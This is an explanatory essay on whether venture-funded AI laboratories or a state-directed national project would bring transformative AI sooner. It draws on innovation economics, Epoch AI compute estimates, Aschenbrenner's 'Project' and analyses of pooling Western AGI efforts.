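# Whether private investment brings transformative AI sooner than state-directed development would

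## The question and its terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did, usually by automating most cognitive work. No system has done this yet. The companies that come closest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) with money from investors and customers, and they compete for both. Governments fund research, buy AI products and write rules for them, but companies own the leading projects.

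Some people think private investment brings transformative AI sooner than any government would. Others think a determined state could move faster, or that ownership makes little difference. The dispute matters to people who work on AI safety because earlier arrival leaves less time for alignment work, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

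### What counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. His rough version is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed version that a system can meet in any of three ways:

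- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

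Readers tended to underestimate the size of the change that "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributed this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

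The definition of transformative AI is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would look like. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a stricter test, requiring unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans.

The choice between these versions could change the answer. A company that depends on customers has good reason to automate work that people now do for wages. Governments order surveillance systems and autonomous weapons, and a state could conceivably reach a transition by that route while lagging badly in office software. The usual test is the automation of cognitive work, which is close to what firms already sell products to do.

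### What AI progress is made of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, identifies three inputs that drive frontier AI: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and researchers often count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for the models that use the most has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

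Economists often combine compute and algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a model's capability depends on the product A × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. At the growth rates above, that product would rise ten- to thirtyfold a year. This approach assumes that an algorithmic improvement helps small and large models equally, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt it. In that study of language models, improvements that work equally well at every scale accounted for only a minor share of the efficiency gains, and most of the rest appeared only as compute increased. If that pattern holds, a developer with more compute benefits more from the same published paper.

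The remaining input is skilled people, who find better algorithms, prepare the data and keep the machines running. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of whether countries can build their own frontier AI, estimates that specialised chips make up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff a quarter to half. AI may increasingly supply some of this labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* writes the number of effective researchers that AI adds as N = K × C^γ, where K is the amount of compute running the models, C is their capability, and γ sets how strongly capability affects the number. An organisation with more compute would then also have more effective researchers.

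### Training, inference and capital expenditure

A training run is the computation that produces a model. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less compute and much more human labour.

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes up a small part of an AI company's spending on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and about 9.6% of it went to final runs. At the smaller Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic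 data and models that were never released. The estimates have wide error bars, but at all three companies most of the money went to finding out what works.

Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do work. It used to need little compute compared with training. Newer "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need much more compute each time someone uses them. Chips can't serve customers and train the next model at the same time, so every developer has to divide its chips between inference and training.

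Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The company that buys these assets is often not the one that trains the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, found that OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and rented it from cloud providers. The rent was a running cost for OpenAI, but the providers had already recorded the same chips as capex, so adding the laboratories' compute bills to the cloud companies' capex counts some of the money twice. Ownership is also a poor guide to how much compute a company's frontier laboratory uses. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, while their frontier laboratories use perhaps half of that.

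### Who pays, who chooses, who gains

The words "private" and "state" each cover who pays for the work, who chooses its goal, and who keeps what it earns, and a project can be private in one of these respects and state-run in another. Five common arrangements divide these roles differently.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the goal | Who keeps the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-funded laboratory | Investors, and customers as sales grow | Founders and managers, under pressure from investors | Shareholders and staff |
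| Government contractor | Taxpayers, usually as the work proceeds | The agency that writes the contract | The state gets the product; the firm gets its fee and the know-how |
| Advance purchase | Investors at first, taxpayers on delivery | The state names the product; the firm picks the method | The firm gets the profit; the state gets the product |
| State-backed investment fund | Taxpayers or state banks, often beside private investors | The state picks the industry; managers pick the products | All shareholders, the state among them |
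| National laboratory | Taxpayers | A ministry or legislature | The state, and the public where results are open |

Anthropic is an example of the top row. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company had about $9.7 billion in expenses and $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025, so customers covered a little under half of the cost and investors the rest. About $4.1 billion went to research compute, $2.7 billion to inference, and $2.9 billion to staff and other costs. Epoch AI calls the estimate somewhat speculative because the exact accounting is uncertain. Even so, investors were clearly paying for models whose returns lay in the future, and they would stop if they ceased to believe in those returns.

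The other rows have examples outside frontier AI. In 2020 the United States government agreed to buy 100 million doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it, so Pfizer bore the risk of failure and chose the method. China's National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund takes shares in chip companies. The US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, but a contractor runs it, so even a national laboratory may have private managers.

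In profit-driven development, investors and customers pay for the work and choose what is built according to the return they expect. In state-directed development, a government sets the goal and pays for or commands most of the resources, whoever does the work. State-directed development therefore includes work by private contractors as well as national laboratories. Advance purchases and state funds fall in between, and a conclusion about one form of state involvement may not apply to the others. Private funders do not always seek profit. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, with funders who, as Karnofsky noted, had committed $1 billion.

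The column on gains bears most directly on speed because it shows who has a reason to begin. Research on chips and software benefits people who never paid for it, and a decision-maker who ignores those benefits invests less than would be best for society. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an optional setting for this effect. Private investors underinvest in this way whenever rivals can copy the result. A government could in principle count the whole benefit, but it would have to care about it, and its officials do not receive a share of it.

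### What "sooner" compares

The claim that private investment brings transformative AI sooner compares the actual world with a counterfactual one in which someone else led the work. Nobody can observe the second, so the evidence is indirect and has to come from past state programmes, countries where the government plays a larger part, and economic models. The main version of *GATE*, for example, has a single benevolent planner choose all investment, because Epoch AI wanted to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. This is sensible for studying growth, but it leaves this version unable to compare investment by firms with investment by governments.

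The counterfactual must also specify when state direction begins. A national project is a government-led programme that pools a country's compute and staff. If a government took over today's leading laboratories in such a project, it would inherit everything the firms had learned, whereas a government that had led from the start, with no firms to learn from, would have had to make those discoveries itself. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A project that began four years later would therefore benefit from six halvings and need about one sixty-fourth of the compute for the same result, but only because others had made that progress in the meantime.

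How much latecomers save is uncertain. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company behind the frontier can skip many experiments and so should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the question of which system would start a serious effort earlier with the question of which would finish faster once it had started. If an effort starts in year S and takes D years, transformative AI arrives in year S + D. Private investment brings it sooner only if its head start is longer than any extra time it needs.

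Suppose firms start in 2015 and take 20 years, so they build transformative AI in 2035. A state that needs only 12 years but starts in 2025 would finish in 2037, two years after the firms. If the same state started in 2021, it would finish in 2033, two years before them. Which route is sooner depends on both start date and speed, so it isn't enough to show only that governments can build quickly or that companies started first.

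Firms may have an advantage in starting. An investor who expects to keep a good part of the return can begin without persuading a legislature, and when there are many investors, only a few need to believe in the idea. A government usually needs wide agreement, and its officials may see little benefit in being early. The firms' advantage weakens the further off the product is. *GATE* has a second optional setting for investors who are unsure whether more compute will automate more work, and Epoch AI expects such doubt to reduce investment. Where the doubt is great and rivals can copy the results, public money may be the only funding available, and governments paid for much of the field's early research.

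A committed state may be better placed than private firms to finish developing transformative AI. *GATE* includes adjustment costs, the frictions that slow a rapid build-up of chips, factories and data centres. A firm will bear these costs only as far as the expected return justifies. A government that treats the goal as urgent can keep spending beyond that point, back several approaches at once, and give its project legal priority for electricity and equipment. It could also pool the compute and research results that competitors keep separate. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute between them, and they split that share among rival projects that do not disclose their failed experiments to one another. But rivals try different approaches, and a single programme that picks the wrong one has no competitor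 whose results could reveal the mistake.

### An exchange from 2024

In January 2024 the socialist magazine Jacobin published *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story by the journalist Garrison Lovely about the economic forces behind AI development and the risk that AI could destroy humanity. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, on his newsletter Obsolete, Lovely wrote that the vast majority of money spent on AI goes into making it more capable, autonomous and profitable. Readers debated this beneath a summary he posted online, and the discussion covered the main positions on the question. One objected that capitalism is not the only system that drives people to build dangerous technology, and cited the Soviet Union and China. Another replied that capitalism rewards people for accumulating capital, including computers, while officials in a planned economy could order the same spending but would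 have little reason to. Lovely thought that firms would pursue advanced AI more aggressively than governments, which have stability and popular support to protect. The first reader then agreed that capitalism probably does advance AI faster, but doubted that the difference was large enough to matter much for the risk of extinction.

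## The case that private investment is faster

In the 2024 exchange beneath Lovely's summary, the reader who expected capitalism to speed up AI gave an argument with three premises:

- AI progress comes mainly from accumulating computer capital, the machines that train models and run them for users.
- People accumulate capital readily where they can own it and draw income from it.
- Officials who would not profit from the machines have only weak reasons to buy them on the same scale.

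The reader gave the example of a centrally planned government that could, in theory, spend 20% of GDP on computers. Its politicians and bureaucrats would gain little more from this than everyone else. In an economy with private property and market prices, investors would spend that much of their own accord once they expected huge returns. The reader thought Microsoft, Meta and Google were buying so much compute because they expected to profit from owning it.

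A rough calculation shows how wide the gap in incentives can be. Suppose an AI project creates $1 trillion of value and the gains reach all 340 million Americans equally. The official who approved it receives about $3,000, like everyone else. If a company ran the project and kept only a tenth of the value, a founder with a 1% stake would receive $1 billion.

The premise about computers is roughly right for recent years, but progress also depends on researchers who find better algorithms. Chips are easy to own because a rival has to buy its own, whereas a departing employee can take a better training method to a competitor. Companies therefore have a stronger incentive to accumulate chips than ideas.

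The managers of a large company also spend other people's money, which weakens the contrast between owners and officials. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the classic economic analysis of why markets neglect research, pointed out that shareholders limit their risk by holding small stakes in many firms, and that managers then do not receive the full reward of their decisions. Profit sharing and executive pay only partly fix this. He also thought that motives other than money had mattered a good deal to the governments and private donors who supported research. An official with no financial stake in a project may still want prestige or a military victory, so the premise about officials holds better in ordinary times than in emergencies.

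### Labour costs and political stability

Lovely gave his own version of the argument in a 2024 interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* He was discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the cognitive work people do, and do it better. Wages are among the largest costs of almost any business, so a system that did the same work more cheaply would raise profits directly. A firm could also run it faster and in as many copies as it needed.

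A government has more goals to balance, which Lovely listed as stability, economic growth, military and geopolitical advantage, popular support and international respect. AGI would probably help with growth and military strength, but it could damage stability and support. Lovely doubted that society was ready for the economies some theorists have imagined, which double in size every year. Mass job loss would be a more immediate problem. American welfare rules generally require people to look for work, and he did not think they could cope with 90% unemployment.

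He also thought companies had less to fear from a bad outcome. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while their possible gains have no limit. He suggested that, for a corporation, human extinction is therefore about as bad as bankruptcy in 20 years. If he is right, firms will take gambles that a cautious government would refuse, and so reach advanced AI sooner.

The argument about wages has a gap, because the company that builds the AI is usually not the one that saves on labour. It sells to employers, and if several developers sell similar systems, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running them. Employers and their customers then keep most of the saving. The developer's incentive therefore depends on how long it can stay ahead of its rivals, which may be only a few months.

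Profit may also pull development towards something short of AGI. Lovely's rule of thumb was that more capable and more autonomous models earn more, but he noted that very capable models are expensive to run, so a firm may do better by making its existing models cheaper. He also cited the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that partial autonomy is more profitable than full autonomy because customers don't want software that sets its own priorities.

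Not everyone accepts that governments would hesitate. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely in an interview that a socialist society would still have strong incentives to build AGI. Lovely granted that this might be true but still thought firms' incentives were much stronger.

### What rivalry adds

A firm with competitors is under pressure to move quickly. Lovely's example was Google's reaction to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. Google declared a "code red", accepted more risk and hurried out its own chatbot, Bard, over internal objections. The episode is good evidence that competition speeds up releases. It is weaker evidence that competition speeds up research, because Google already had the technology and had chosen to hold it back.

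Economic theory offers a reason for that earlier caution. Arrow compared a monopolist's gain from an invention with the gain to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist sells 20 units at $80 and makes a $400 profit. Competing firms sell 40 units at $60 and make no profit. Then suppose someone finds a cheaper way to make the product.

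| Who gains from the invention | Cost falls from $60 to $50 | Cost falls from $60 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, in extra profit | $225 | $1,625 |
| Outside inventor, in royalties from competing firms | $400 | $2,025 |
| Society, if everyone could use the invention free | $450 | $3,250 |

A monopolist gains less from an innovation than a new entrant does, because the new profit partly replaces profit it already had. Google may have been in this position before ChatGPT, since a chatbot that answers questions competes with a search engine, while OpenAI had no search business to protect.

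But the advantage of competition shrinks as inventions get bigger. In the example, the outside inventor's reward is almost 1.8 times the monopolist's for the small improvement and only 1.25 times for the large one. The profits from transformative AI would far exceed those of any existing business, so a monopolist that believed it was close to building it would have almost as much reason to hurry as a newcomer. Rivalry probably matters more for the many smaller steps along the way, each of which makes an existing product obsolete.

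Models of patent races give another reason to expect private investment to be faster. In the simplest, several firms compete for a prize that only the first to finish wins. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, and each firm's laboratory costs $20 billion and has an even chance of success within ten years. If several succeed, each is equally likely to have been first. With four laboratories, each firm can expect to win about $23 billion on average. With five, that would fall to about $19 billion, less than a laboratory costs, so four firms enter.

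If the product is also worth $100 billion to society, only two of those laboratories justify their cost. A third raises the chance of success from 75% to 87.5%, which is worth $12.5 billion but costs $20 billion. Firms enter anyway because some of what they hope to win would otherwise have gone to a rival. Progress is therefore faster than a careful planner would pay for. Four laboratories have a 94% chance of delivering within the decade, compared with 75% for two.

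Whether four laboratories is too many depends on how much of an invention's value the winner keeps. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites past estimates for drug companies that generally range from 2% to 20%. If the winner keeps 20%, the product is worth $500 billion to society, and four laboratories is the right number. For the question of speed, the number of laboratories a government would fund instead matters more.

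AI differs from a patent race because the second company to finish can still sell its product. That weakens the incentive to come first, though a company that falls far behind may lose its customers, staff and investors.

### Many attempts at once

Rivals also try different methods. Arrow thought variety mattered most at the beginning of a line of research, when nobody can tell which approach is best. A sensible programme starts many projects and drops the weaker ones as results come in. If ten independent approaches each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one works.

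But his reasoning requires results to flow freely between projects, so that each decision about what to try next can draw on everything learned so far. Competing firms keep their results to themselves, so private competition supplies variety but loses some of the learning.

In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described what happens when a government gives up competition too early. He compared two ways the American military had bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and the Army Air Corps tested them against each other in flight. The winner got a production contract and the losers lost their investment. Later the Air Force chose a winner from drawings and cost estimates, then paid that company's development costs plus a fee. Companies made optimistic promises, and the Air Force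 tended to favour the most optimistic. Once it had chosen, no rival remained to keep the winner working hard, and unrealistic specifications sometimes caused long delays.

Hitch's comparison supports competition more than it supports private ownership, because the military was the customer in both periods. Under the earlier system, it promised to buy from whoever succeeded, as in an advance purchase. The military's reason for changing the policy is also relevant to AI, because private rivals drop out when a single attempt becomes expensive enough. By the late 1950s a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, and Hitch thought no aircraft company could take that risk alone.

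### Knowledge that others can copy

The theory so far assumes that inventors get paid, but often they don't. Arrow gave three reasons to expect private firms to spend too little on research.

Research is risky, and nobody can insure it properly, because insurance against failure would weaken the motive to succeed. The best private solution is a large corporation that acts as its own insurer by running many projects, each small relative to its total revenue. Google fits this description fairly well, unlike a company that has staked its future on its next model.

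Inventors can also keep only part of the value of what they learn. Suppose tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that purpose benefits, and so does anyone who is prompted to test related metals. No workable patent law would let the inventor charge them all. Selling the information privately is hard too, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

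The third reason is that an idea costs the same to discover whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. Society does best when everyone can use it for free, but then the inventor earns nothing. Any price that rewards the inventor also keeps some people from using the idea.

These problems are worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research. Such work pays only if a firm can keep others from using the results, and that secrecy slows everyone else down. Arrow cited Richard Nelson's 1959 article *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* as taking a similar view.

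AI companies have some protection against copying. They can sell a model's answers without handing over the model, and a leaked method is often less useful to a rival with little compute. But a company that invents a fundamentally better method can't count on keeping it to itself for long.

Arrow compared markets with an ideal, though, and real governments fall short of it too. He reported Hitch's view that government agencies are biased against risky research and centralise too much. A private sector that does too little research may still do more than the state would in its place.

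### Why firms avoid long waits

Budish and colleagues looked for direct evidence that firms avoid research that takes a long time to pay off. They chose cancer drugs because trial lengths there are fairly predictable. A developer must usually show that patients live longer, which takes more time when the patients would have survived for years anyway. A private company funded a 3-year trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in men with early, localised prostate cancer.

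An 18-year trial is unattractive to a firm partly because it leaves little time for patent-protected sales. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies normally file before trials begin. A 3-year trial would therefore leave about 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial about 2, although American law can restore up to five years. Firms may also be more impatient than society is. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar earned 18 years from now is worth 18 cents today, compared with 42 cents at 5%.

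The economists matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 patient groups, most of them defined by cancer type and stage. Metastatic cancers, with a five-year survival rate of about 10%, had nearly 12,000 trials, while localised cancers, with a rate of about 70%, had about 6,000. Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

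This pattern could have another explanation, such as early cancers being harder to treat with drugs. To check, the economists looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood-cell counts as a surrogate endpoint, an early measure used in place of survival. Trials of these cancers need not take longer when patients live longer, and research on them did not fall as survival time rose. Patients seem to have benefited. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), a plain-language account of the study, survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for both the deadlier and the milder blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were mostly for the deadlier ones.

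Budish and colleagues also found that both public and private funders did less research where trials took longer, but the drop was significantly larger for private funders. This comparison is less certain because about half of the trials had no sponsor information, though the economists saw no reason why the missing data should vary with survival time. Cancer prevention fits the same pattern, since all six prevention technologies approved in the United States had relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. The economists estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trial times.

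The study can't separate the effect of patents from that of impatience, which limits what it implies for AI. AI companies probably rely less on patents than drug companies do, so shrinking patent terms would matter less to them. Impatience would still matter, but AI developers earn money before they reach transformative AI by selling each model along the way, and investors can watch sales and test scores rise. Rather like surrogate endpoints, these measures let private investors fund a distant goal through a series of short projects.

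Surrogate endpoints can mislead, though. A drug that lowers a prostate cancer patient's PSA, a blood marker, may not help him live longer. Similarly, a model can improve on tests and sell well without bringing developers closer to automating most cognitive work.

### Which stages of AI development the argument covers

Private investment has its clearest advantage in scaling, when developers already have a method that improves with more compute. The main input is something a company can own, the next model is a year or two away, and customers will pay for it. All three of the reader's premises are therefore close to true, and rivalry adds pressure to move quickly. The argument also holds for deploying models in businesses, since employers will pay for cheaper labour whether or not the wider economy is ready for it.

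The case for private investment is much weaker for the early research that made scaling possible. Economic theory predicts that firms will do little research when a product is decades away and anyone can use the results, and public money sustained much of the field. A comparison that starts in the 2010s leaves out this period and so overstates the case for private investment.

Today's AI companies pay for a great deal of algorithmic research because a small lead is valuable and compute helps them exploit it, but they have less reason to fund an idea that might take 15 years to work. This weakness will cause little delay if scaling current methods leads all the way to transformative AI. If another basic discovery is needed, private firms could lose much of their advantage, unless the largest are now rich enough to fund long-term research as a small part of their business.

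Rising costs could weaken the case even for scaling. If each new generation of models costs several times as much as the last, fewer companies will be able to build one, as happened with aircraft. If only two or three developers remained, they would still have reason to hurry, but they would try fewer approaches and face fewer rivals.

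## The case that a determined state would be faster

Rising costs can also support the view that a determined state would be faster. If only two or three companies can afford to build the next model, a government that merged them would lose few independent attempts and gain control of most of the chips. Proponents argue that only a government can make rivals pool their compute, give one project first claim on electricity and equipment, and guard its secrets against foreign spies.

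### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think this required literal nationalisation. The leading laboratories and cloud companies could merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture that worked under a defence contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

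A state would gain speed by concentrating talent and computing power. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project to bring together the West's best scientists, use every chip it could find and put the American economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions more. A company can't do this, because it can't order a competitor to hand over its data centres or a utility to serve it first.

He devoted more of his case to secrecy, but secrecy affects who is ahead more than how soon anyone builds transformative AI. He thought China could easily steal the models and methods of private laboratories, and that no company could stop it without help from the intelligence services. Better security would keep a rival from catching up, but it wouldn't make the leader any faster. The measures he had in mind, including extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for researchers to leave, would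 probably slow hiring and research.

Aschenbrenner did not have much faith in government either. He expected it to be late and clumsy at first and then to work very fast, as it did with Covid-19, when Congress eventually appropriated more than 10% of GDP within a few weeks. Even so, he thought it would take a couple of years to tighten security, prepare officials and build a working merged laboratory, so he wanted the government to begin early.

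By late 2026 the government was more involved, but the laboratories were still separate private companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The act lets the president put chosen orders ahead of others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had thought about nationalisation but that it didn't seem very likely on the current path.

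The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed something similar in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It wanted government and business to work together but did not set out an investment plan. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. His argument is a reason to want AGI sooner, but it does not show that a government would develop it faster.

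### How much compute a state could gather

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run could be if the US government started a project that pooled private companies' compute and spent a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme at its peak. They assumed three years of spending at Apollo's peak share, which would be about $244 billion a year today, and based the calculation on Nvidia's H100 chip, which provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar.

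| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget for hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion |
| Computing power bought in the first year | $195 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Total after three years, if each dollar buys 30% more every year | 4.3 × 10²¹ × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Theoretical limit for a 100-day run | 1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
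| Chips reach 40% of their top speed | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Numbers stored in 8 bits, not 16, which doubles the speed | × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The result is nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Berg and Ho estimate that this is about two years ahead of the existing trend.

They checked this with a second estimate, based on the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. Nvidia was on course to sell an average of about $230 billion of hardware a year. At that rate, the country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lies between the two estimates and is about 500 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 3, the largest known model at the time.

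The two budgets are almost the same, so the state in this calculation adds very little money. Private buyers were already on track for Apollo-scale spending and have since passed it. The speed-up comes almost entirely from pooling chips for a single training run instead of dividing them among rivals.

Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's chips in one project would by itself put the largest training run about a year ahead of trend. The largest project would have four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise, even if it put the same share of its chips into its biggest run and got no extra help with electricity. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. The gain would come only once, because after the merger the project's compute would grow no faster than the country's supply of chips.

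To gain a second year, the project would have to put a much larger share of its chips into one run than companies do. A 100-day run on every chip would take 27% of a year's computing time, while OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. During those 100 days, the project would have no chips left for experiments or customers. A government could order that, but a company that depends on sales would find it very hard to do. Whether the run would produce a better model depends on how much the project still needed to learn before starting it.

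### Weak points in the estimate

Berg and Ho assumed a national project with ample money and political support, and asked how far it could get. They did not predict that one would happen. Three years of purchases ending in 2027 would have had to start in 2025, and no such programme began.

The closest thing to it is the much smaller Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research by linking AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. Official descriptions compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme. But federal commitments come to just over $5 billion, about 2% of one year's budget in the calculation. The Department of Energy divided the first awards among 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities. The mission applies AI to science and was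 never meant to build AGI, so it is only a rough test of political will.

Political support and chips may also be hard to get at the same time. A war over Taiwan is one of the events most likely to make Congress pay for a national project, but Berg and Ho noted that such a war would also make it harder for Nvidia to supply the chips.

The calculation leaves out the effect of a huge new buyer on chip prices, but ordinary price rises matter less. If prices rose by 50%, the same budget would buy a third less compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would delay progress by only about three months, and a doubling of prices would delay it by about five.

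Adding chips can't speed up some of the work. Developers normally scale up in steps and run smaller tests before each large run to find out what might go wrong. At the usual rate, a 500-fold increase takes almost four years and several generations of models. Berg and Ho suggested that this need for testing may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer, and much more human effort, than expected. If a national project trained three intermediate models, each with a 100-day run and two months of analysis, those models alone would take about 16 months. That would fit into the two and a half years between Berg and Ho's article and the end of 2027, but not if the government also started as slowly as Aschenbrenner expected.

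Electricity may be a bigger problem than the estimate suggests. Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City uses on average. American companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. It could also requisition power from plants near large data centres already under construction, which Berg and Ho estimated would take about 2% of the generating capacity of Texas, or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

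In their notes, Berg and Ho started with a server of eight H100s, which draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million of these chips would need about 38 GW, including cooling. Newer, more efficient chips would cut that to roughly 18.5 GW. They then multiplied by 0.4, because they expected chips to reach 40% of their top speed, and got 7.4 GW. That last step is doubtful, because chips fall short of their top speed largely when they are waiting for data, and a waiting chip still draws much of its power. If the chips drew 80% of their maximum, the project would need almost 15 GW, far more than all the planned gas capacity. That is about 7% of the generating capacity of Texas, or more than 20% of Pennsylvania's.

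Berg and Ho chose a single site because it was the hardest case, but a project could ease the problem by dividing the run between several sites. The second year is much less certain than the year gained from pooling, because only the second depends on faster power construction.

### One project or several

These calculations count a project's chips but leave out how well people would run it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered both in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on what would happen if the West merged its AGI projects or closed all but one. They agreed that pooling compute would speed up American development, but thought a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. They couldn't tell which effect would be larger.

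China's reaction adds to the uncertainty. Beijing would infer from a merger that the United States considered AGI decisive, so it might pool its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently than the United States had. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, and put more effort into stealing its models. Hadshar and Davidson cared mainly about the size of the American lead, which could shrink if both countries accelerated. The first transformative AI, whoever builds it, would probably arrive sooner if China accelerated and later if it blockaded Taiwan.

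Pooling laboratories into one project brings more compute but fewer ideas, and the two effects can be compared in terms of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose pooling gives the project 4.5 times the compute of the largest private developer, and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year under competition. If the project needed two years to make the algorithmic progress that competing firms make in one, it would lose its advantage after about 2.7 years. If it worked at three-quarters of their pace, the advantage would last about 5.5 years, and at nine-tenths almost 14. The merged laboratories would also start by sharing methods they had kept from one another, which would extend all of these periods. Pooling therefore looks best if transformative AI is close, because slower algorithmic progress would have less time to cancel the one-off gain.

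When Hadshar and Davidson posted the analysis online, one reader objected that centralising would probably slow progress massively, and that they had missed this, the most important consideration. Another reader asked whether the American nuclear weapons programme had been slow for that reason. The objector replied that the Manhattan Project had no Western rivals to replace, so it showed only that doing something is faster than not doing it. He thought nuclear fusion was a better comparison, because many groups were trying different reactor designs in the 1960s and learning quickly, but progress became very slow after supporters of one design, a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century.

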